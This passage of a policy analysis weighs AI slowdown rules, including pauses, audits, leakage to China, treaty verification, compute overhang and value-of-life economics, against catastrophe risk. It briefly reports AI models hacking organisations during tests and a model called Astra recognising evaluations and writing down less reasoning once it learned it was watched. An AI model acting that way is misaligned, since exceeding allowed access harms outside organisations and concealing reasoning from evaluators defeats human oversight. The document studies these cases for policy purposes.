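Rules that put computing power into safety research early helped in every version. The risk ceiling had both the best and the worst single result. It slows developers only when the danger is already high, and by then a delay can add more danger than it removes. Westover has a similar worry about slowing down late. A ceiling can also allow more risk than it seems to. If the hazard stayed exactly at Gan's limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would add up to 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The strict policy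 does much better only because it keeps the hazard far below the limit most of the time.

The size of the benefit also depends on the starting risk. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, and everything else in the model stayed the same, the strict policy would cut it to a little under 2%. That would still remove about nine tenths of the risk, but the reduction would be 23 percentage points instead of 67. With a starting risk of 5%, the reduction would be less than 5 points, although customers would lose the same services in each case.

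### Milder rules and short delays

Disclosure and audits don't free up time or computing power, so they can't start the chain by themselves. They can still help indirectly by showing governments what has gone wrong, which may lead to stronger rules, and by letting rivals check each other's promises. In some of the race models, that is enough for companies to slow down.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers may leave a lot undisclosed without a duty to report incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed it in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. OpenAI had admitted to the attack on Hugging Face nine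 days earlier, which may have prompted the review. A reporting deadline could make developers disclose such cases sooner, but only if the law's definition of an incident covers them.

A voluntary delay does free some time. Anthropic used its six-week delay to tighten security and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

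But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms, and those improvements will go into the model when training starts in January.

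Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capability research. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it would repeat with every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day waits would add up to a 37-day delay by the time superintelligence arrives, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would add up to about four months. Research would slow only a little during each wait, because developers could keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

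Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much these delays might reduce the danger. The table below treats each delay as an initial pause for every developer, with safety research continuing at its usual pace.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 75% |
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days | Just under 75% |
| 14-day wait before each model does research | 37 days | 71% |
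| 60-day wait before each model does research | 126 days | 62% |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year | 40% |

The last figure is the judgment that Gan started from, so it isn't a new result. The forecasts also measure delays to slightly different milestones, and much of the delay from a waiting period comes late, when time may be worth less. The table probably exaggerates what one company can do alone, since its rivals would keep going. But it also leaves out the security holes Anthropic fixed and the staff it moved, which may matter more than two or three days.

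A six-week delay should cost Anthropic's shareholders only about 1% of the company's value, by the earlier calculation, but it does very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The measures in the table that make a large difference would slow growth year after year, and they would cost shareholders much more.

### What developers do with bad test results

A binding test or audit would reduce danger only if developers acted on the results, as they sometimes have without any law requiring it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks when it found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. That September, it halted the rollout of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised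 concerns.

Developers have also loosened their promises when these became inconvenient. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to fully define its next, stricter safety level before releasing a model as risky as Opus 4, but released Opus 4 without doing so. The company replied that it had since revised the policy and that the new version specified when the stricter level would apply. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

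*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the clearest example of the problem, the outside tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. When it learned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

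If a regulator had to approve models before release, an answer like that could have kept Astra off the market. It is harder to say how much danger this would have removed. OpenAI could still have run the model internally, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing, so a rule about release alone would not have prevented it. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, "we can't tell" may also become the usual answer. The regulator would then have to approve models without knowing whether they were safe, or refuse them all until someone invented a better test.

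## How strong rules could fail or add risk

A strong rule that slows developers' growth makes them less valuable even if it doesn't make anyone safer, for example because the dangerous work moves to another country. Critics describe five main ways a rule could fail to improve safety. Some would bring *f*, the fraction of the danger that the rule removes, close to zero. Others would add a new danger, *r*.

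| How the rule fails | Which strong rules could fail this way | What happens to company value |
|---|---|---|
| Development moves elsewhere | National rules, or rules with large exemptions | Regulated companies lose and outsiders gain |
| Officials regulate the wrong danger | Badly designed rules | Companies lose and nobody gains |
| The state becomes too powerful | Any, but mainly rules that leave a lot to officials' judgment | Depends on whom officials favour |
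| Chips and ideas pile up | Any rule that ends or collapses suddenly | Falls during the pause and may recover afterwards |
| Careless developers get ahead | Rules that slow some developers more than others | Moves from careful companies to careless ones |

### Leakage

Leakage is the movement of dangerous development to places or companies that a rule does not reach. If only American developers slow down, Chinese ones may build the same systems a little later, beyond the reach of American officials. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown on these grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, who shares part of this worry, writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

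Most estimates put the American lead over China at well under a year. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at six to nine. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites a Stanford University finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. These figures measure different things, and a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

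A rival six months behind would probably need more than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese developers get much of their progress from American ones. They use American algorithms, and they train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique known as distillation. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this:

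months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

*δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying closes 13% of the gap each month and *u* is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. Copying initially supplies about 80% of its progress.

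A year may be too optimistic. Gan's main scenario implies that China's own research achieves only what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. Freedom Frequency says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, which would give China about 14% of the American total. If Chinese researchers used all of that as well as the leader does, Gan's figures suggest that they would catch up in about eight months.

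How a country uses the time also matters. Gan adds a foreign follower to the model from the previous section. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
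| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last two rules make the leader's development safer but raise the total danger. They slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower gets close while both countries are running very dangerous models.

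The first column of results depends on the large assumption that the winner can make the other country's AI harmless, perhaps with a defensive system. If nobody can do that, even the best national rule Gan tested leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe.

The most common reply to the leakage argument is that America has far more chips than China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calculates that safety rules adding 1 to 2% to training costs would shrink a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. But that calculation is for mild rules. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap would cut capability research at their example company from 64% of its computing power to 15%. If Chinese developers stayed at 64%, a sevenfold American advantage in research computing would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

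Chip exports would matter a lot under a rule that strong. Alexander cites a forecast that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if the government let companies sell advanced chips to China. The think tank CNAS (2025) says smuggling has already eroded the American lead.

A national slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil or steal. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so racing ahead might only give China a better model. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying gives the leader about three more months. If the leader uses them for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%.

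China may not try to take the lead. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI across the economy rather than build AGI. They could change their minds if China got ahead.

Much of the dispute depends on how heavily Chinese labs rely on American ones, and evidence about that may arrive soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If blocking distillation slows Chinese labs that much, an American pause would slow them too, but if they keep pace anyway, a purely national rule would have less time to work.

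Development can also move to exempt companies in the same country. This is harder under a limit on computing power than under a rule with a revenue threshold, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips no matter who trains it.

### Checking a promise to pause

If China paused too, most of the leakage problem would disappear. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause in both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. Such a deal looks politically distant. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment than a pause.

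Each country would also need to know that the other was keeping its promise. In Gan's model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

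3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5

This requires *q* to be only about 32%. That chance of detection would make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for in this example.

Monitoring also gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors have less time to catch a later programme, so each country has to pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

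| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and can check it | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

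The scenario in the last row is a reason to negotiate early. If China obtained as many chips as the United States, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which would leave inspectors too little time.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so these numbers are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. The results change a lot when the payoffs use the model's own risk of catastrophe instead. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, and the follower would know it. If the risk is 25%, a pause is worth so little to each country that neither will pay for the monitoring beyond the first few days.

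Researchers who have studied verification are cautiously hopeful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet but argue that inspectors who can visit data centres could often do without them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks governments could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. They would need to start early, with affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a basic inspection system they could expand quickly.

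Preparation would protect company value too. The AI Futures Project warns that without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other. Developers would then lose sales as well as growth. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends, among other steps, using existing talks with China to prepare verification measures. Trial inspections would also show how much monitoring costs, which Gan could only guess.

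### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

A rule that binds every developer in the world can still target the wrong risks. In one story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, regulators won't approve a company's new model until a safety researcher fixes a minor flaw: it is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos. She is far more worried about abilities that nobody has fully explored, but she has found nothing dangerous in two months of looking, so her manager orders her to work only on the regulators' problem. In another story, officials approve huge computing requests from defence contractors and refuse a harmless experiment on how models work.

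Diverting effort like this could do real harm. Suppose developers had to pay for irrelevant tests that took up half the computing power they use for safety research. By Gan's formulas, researchers would learn about 15% more slowly, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed would rise from 75% to about 82%.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that legislators are likely to focus on the wrong danger. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatens humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok also points to the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires reviews of construction projects. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment now obstructs clean energy.

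In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepts that regulation often goes wrong and recalls calling regulatory capture the most likely outcome. But he thinks the world is in more danger without rules, and compares regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Richard Ngo replies that people who expect disaster should be especially careful not to make things worse, in case they are wrong about how bad things are.

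Their disagreement is partly about *p*, the chance of catastrophe without the rule. An operation with a 5% risk of killing the patient makes sense if the disease is usually fatal, but not if it kills one patient in a hundred.

Kokotajlo also likes a pause because it is harder to corrupt than a more subtle rule. If officials are stopping all capability research, they don't have to decide which danger matters most. The same is partly true of a cap on research computing, though someone still has to decide what counts as research. These blunt rules also cost companies the most, so legislators have to choose between keeping that cost down and making the rules hard to misdirect.

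Regulators could check whether they were testing for the right things. If companies' own researchers kept finding serious problems that the official tests had missed, those tests would be a poor use of money.

### A state with too much power

Tabarrok doubts that governments would slow down their own AI. They compete with other governments and want better weapons, surveillance and propaganda, so he expects them to restrict private developers while building military systems. He compares this to nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian reactors strictly while racing to build bombs. Rules that restrict only private developers would reduce the value of private companies and leave the most dangerous projects running, possibly with less skilled safety teams.

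Some critics fear a permanent dictatorship. One commenter on Tabarrok's post described the theory that the Soviet Union might have survived with modern surveillance, and added that AI listening through everyone's phone could make organised protest impossible. When another commenter, Wei Dai, asked for a detailed argument, the first admitted that he hadn't seen one.

Humanity would survive under an AI-assisted dictatorship, and a very small number of people would still control AI. A rule that made such a dictatorship more likely could therefore raise the chance of survival and still make the future much worse. One commenter would prefer extinction to a totalitarian state that never changes.

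Leaving AI to companies has a similar problem. According to Kumari, Altman has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two main dangers. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely. Governments can also intervene without an AI law, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

Regulation could also make companies more powerful. In another of the stories about extinction risk, a licensing law bans the most useful open models, so everyone has to buy from a few large companies. Their profits double, and three of them eventually make more than half of all US manufactured goods. Investors would have welcomed this rule, although it didn't make anyone safer.

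Any strong rule gives officials some power, but its design determines how much. A regulator that can only stop dangerous training has less power than a government that builds AI itself. Fixed limits on computing power apply equally to every company, and the AI Futures Project argues that corruption is easier to catch when a rule leaves officials little discretion. Kokotajlo has suggested a more extreme arrangement, a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run. That would spread control among governments but put all AGI research in one place.

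No experiment can show how a government would behave with far more powerful AI, but the way officials use their existing powers is a clue. If they restrict companies they dislike but not friendly companies with similar models, the case for giving them more discretion is weak.

### Overhang

A pause stops developers from building stronger models, but it doesn't stop people from making chips or having ideas. Unused chips and ideas can pile up into an overhang, which developers can use all at once when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls this stockpile "dry tinder" and worries about it most under a long international agreement, which could collapse suddenly.

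In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps doubling during a pause. After a two-year pause, developers have 16 times as much and can do research four times as fast. Progress to AI better than any human expert, which would otherwise take 18 months, takes about 11 months after a one-year pause and six and a half months after a two-year pause. Safety researchers would have much less time to study each new model.

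They would also know more by then, which is why pauses still reduce the danger in that model. A regulator can also limit the jump by ending the pause gradually, with a cap on research that rises over time. But if a new government repealed the rule or a treaty broke down, nobody would enforce the cap. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement with China therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither country could keep its stockpile and race.

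Gan's assumption that chips keep piling up may be wrong. If investors expected a long pause, developers would struggle to raise money for expansion and would buy fewer chips, so the overhang would be small. If investors expected a short pause, they might keep funding data centres to be ready when it ended. The rules that hurt chip makers most would therefore leave the smallest stockpiles of chips.

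Algorithmic ideas can also accumulate during a pause, as Lifland warned about delays to training runs, and they are harder to track than chips. Chip orders in the first months would show how fast hardware was accumulating, but algorithmic progress might stay hidden until someone trained a model with it.

### When careful developers fall behind

A rule can weaken the developers that take safety most seriously. If companies must stop whenever their tests reveal a dangerous ability, a company that tests thoroughly will have to stop more often than one that barely tests, and may lose customers to it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say a good policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious labs or countries. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might carry it out badly.

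A careful company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic, those companies soon took more interest in the same practices. He thinks this works best if the careful company is in the lead.

Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, because it justifies building frontier AI, but there is some evidence for it. After Amodei promised in September to admit independent evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto. OpenAI was also under pressure over the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much Altman was imitating Amodei.

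The best answer to the objection that binding rules hurt careful companies is that, as in the race models, those companies suffer more when no rule makes their rivals wait too. A law could avoid punishing thorough testing by requiring the same outside tests of every company. The objection is strongest against rules that exempt some companies. Kokotajlo's main fear is a selective pause that misses the biggest companies, which most need to stop.

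An American law can't require other countries to be equally cautious, but American researchers can share what they learn. Gan's 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe if the danger lasts until both countries finish. If the trailing country also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would fall to 47%. Sharing everything would give away algorithms that make models more capable, so the AI Futures Project would limit mandatory publication to safety research unless China agreed to publish too.

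## Weighing company value against the chance of survival

A rule can lower the risk of catastrophe and still cost more than it is worth. To compare its costs and benefits, economists put a dollar value on survival using the value of a statistical life, which governments already use to value small reductions in the risk of death in areas such as road safety and air pollution. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use about that figure or slightly more.

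The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the country produces per person in a year. The amount can reasonably exceed a year's output because it buys a better chance at all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty of them, and she could pay it off over a decade or two.

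### Three trillion dollars as a risk of death

The same arithmetic can show how much a rule must reduce risk to justify a given loss in company value. American shares lost about $3 trillion on 5 November, the worst day of the autumn sell-offs. Spread over some 340 million US residents, that is about $8,800 each. At $10 million a life, this equals the value of cutting a person's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points, or 1 in 1,100. A rule that cost shareholders $3 trillion would therefore pass the test if it lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than that. A rule that wiped out all of Anthropic's market value would need to lower it by only 0.05 points.

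Whether 0.09 percentage points is a large reduction depends on the starting risk. A rule would have to remove just under a fiftieth of a 5% risk, but almost a quarter of the 0.38% risk that generalist forecasters estimated.

This sum counts only Americans, but extinction would kill everyone else too. If a life elsewhere counts for even a tenth as much as an American life, the cut in extinction risk needed falls to about 0.03 percentage points.

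### Lost share value is not lost welfare

The $3 trillion is the wrong figure for the cost, though, because it measures shareholders' losses, and society as a whole may lose much less or much more.

Some of the value that a developer's owners lose goes to other people. If a rule makes customers switch to a rival, the rival's owners gain part of it. If the rule forces product prices down, customers gain. Anyone who buys shares after they fall pays less for the same claim on future profits. Share prices can also fall because investors demand a higher return or because hedge funds have to sell, and neither of these deprives anyone of a useful service.

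A rule can set people back by delaying or denying them better models and the research those models would have sped up, and by requiring work on compliance. Share prices are a poor measure of these losses because customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and profits don't include that extra value. Gan's estimates of how much AI service customers would lose under different rules come closer to measuring the losses than any stock index does.

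The correction can therefore go either way, as some invented proportions show.

| What lies behind a $3 trillion fall | Cost to society | Cut in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the loss passes to customers, rivals and new shareholders | $1.5 trillion | 0.04 points |
| The whole loss is real, and customers lose nothing more | $3 trillion | 0.09 points |
| The whole loss is real, and customers lose four times as much again | $15 trillion | 0.44 points |

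Nobody knows which row best fits a rule on frontier AI. A rule whose compliance burden raised prices a little would be near the top, while a long halt that postponed new medicines could be well below the bottom row.

### How much a country should spend

Jones's paper goes beyond the simple multiplication and asks how much of its income a country should give up each year to make AI safer. His first approximation is

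*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, and *δ* is the risk. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, or about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 2% of its income.

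His full model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less as total spending grows. In the main case, the danger arrives once, ten years from now, with a probability of 1%. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger has passed.

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
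|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2%, and gave no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In another 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did almost nothing to reduce it.

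For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones admits there is little reason to think this was the right amount. One per cent of American GDP for ten years is about $2.9 trillion, roughly what shareholders lost on 5 November.

The weak point in Jones's model is the effectiveness of safety spending, because he chose the range of values for it himself. It has the same role as *f*, the fraction of the danger a rule removes, and nobody has measured either. The model also assumes that a country buys safety and that AI arrives on schedule however much the country spends. A rule that slows AI down has a different drawback, because it postpones growth.

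### Growth against extinction

An earlier paper by the same economist, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines how long people should let AI run if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs.

Jones weighs the economic growth AI could bring in a year against the chance that it kills everyone that year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of dying is therefore as bad as a 6% drop in consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% growth, and they should stop taking it.

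How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. At 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and at 3 an eighth.

If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people with a risk aversion of 1 should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on, whatever their risk aversion, because the risk outweighs the growth.

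When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth, delivered immediately, would justify a one-off extinction risk of only 7%.

Longer lives affect the acceptable risk far more than extra money does. If AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from about 5% to 29%. At least in this model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do.

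Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over all important decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Their results vary even more.

| Risk aversion | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the deaths | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
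| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

Each figure is the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. Growiec and Prettner think 1.5 is realistic and conclude that society should build such AI only if the risk is below 0.28%.

At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risks in the two papers differ by a factor of thousands, even though the AI with the lower acceptable risk brings three times the growth. The reason seems to be the value each paper puts on being alive. Jones sets a year of life at six times a year's consumption in every case, to match what American agencies use. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. With Jones's value of six and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk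 would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's very low limits are therefore due as much to the high value they place on a year of life as to risk aversion.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to avoid the danger. At a risk aversion of 1, they would permanently give up 87.5% of it to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so even with this sacrifice, people would be as rich as before after about seven years. In effect, they would be willing to wait at least seven years for safe AI.

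Most strong rules would delay AI, not forbid it, and Jones's formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. For AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a one-off extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points at a risk aversion of 2, or 0.7 points at a risk aversion of 1. If AI would also halve death rates, the required reduction at a risk aversion of 2 rises to about 0.6 points. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research lowered the risk by 35 points, and a fiftieth of that would be enough in all three cases. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. The results first published contained a coding error, but in the corrected version, some pause is worthwhile for certain values of the inputs.

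These calculations assume that someone chooses on behalf of everybody. Growiec and Prettner point out that in practice a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide, and that their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. This supports a binding rule even if nobody can agree on the right number, because a legislature is more likely than a handful of founders to share the public's attitude to risk.

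### Can slower growth be more dangerous?

All the models discussed so far treat a world without advanced AI as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, stopping technological development also carries risk.

Like Gan, they separate the danger of staying at one level of technology, which they call state risk, from the danger of each advance, which they call transition risk. A transition risk disappears once the new technology is established, as Goff (2025) explains in a summary of their work.

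Faster growth reduces state risk by getting people through the dangerous stage sooner. If a stage carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total chance is 26% over thirty years and 14% over fifteen. Growth also makes people richer and therefore willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that the 2024 version of the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

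Faster growth may not change transition risk. If every experiment is equally dangerous, doing them all sooner only brings the same danger earlier. But if ten experiments in one year are more dangerous than one a year for ten years, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first, faster growth adds risk. According to a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

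This is a good argument against stopping technology forever. It is much less useful for judging whether frontier AI is now moving too fast, because the safest speed could be above zero and still well below the present one. The 2024 argument is also about speeding up every sector equally. A cap on capability research that moves computing power into safety research slows one kind of progress and speeds up another, while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

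Below the safest speed, more growth brings both more consumption and less risk, so there is no trade-off. A rule that slowed AI below that speed would reduce company value and make people less safe.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, every day of delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

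His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. At a 97% risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly all of those 42 years would come from a 3% chance of living for centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

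Few people would take such a bet, and Bostrom doesn't suggest they should. He notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this reluctance and for impatience. If people care 3% less about each successive year, that alone lowers the limit in the simple model from 97% to about 44%.

The more useful question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases the best wait is short, typically less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress soon makes the system safe enough to launch, while very slow progress adds too little safety to justify a long wait.

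Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. For many settings, the best plan is therefore to finish the system quickly, then delay its launch by some months or a few years. Gan's main scenario favours an early pause, and the two disagree mainly because they assume different patterns of safety progress. Even Bostrom's plan requires someone who can stop a company from launching a finished and enormously valuable product. A power to refuse release would suit that plan, but a cap on training would not.

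Bostrom's timing models probably exaggerate the harm of a short wait. They assume that one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year, which gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 0.76% of the world's population a year. If superintelligence would save all of those people, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly three quarters of a percentage point to prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive as it allows. Jones's model gives a similar figure when AI halves death rates.

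In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post expects people to quote its surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it may form part of a better one.

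Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting, since they lose everything if humanity dies out but little if AI arrives a few years late. Jones finds an exception if AI makes lives permanently longer. Future people would benefit too, so a planner who cares about them equally might accept a very large risk to get those longer lives. But that result compares AI now with no AI ever. A planner who could get the same long lives a few years later at a lower risk would have strong reason to wait.

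### Tiny and unknown probabilities

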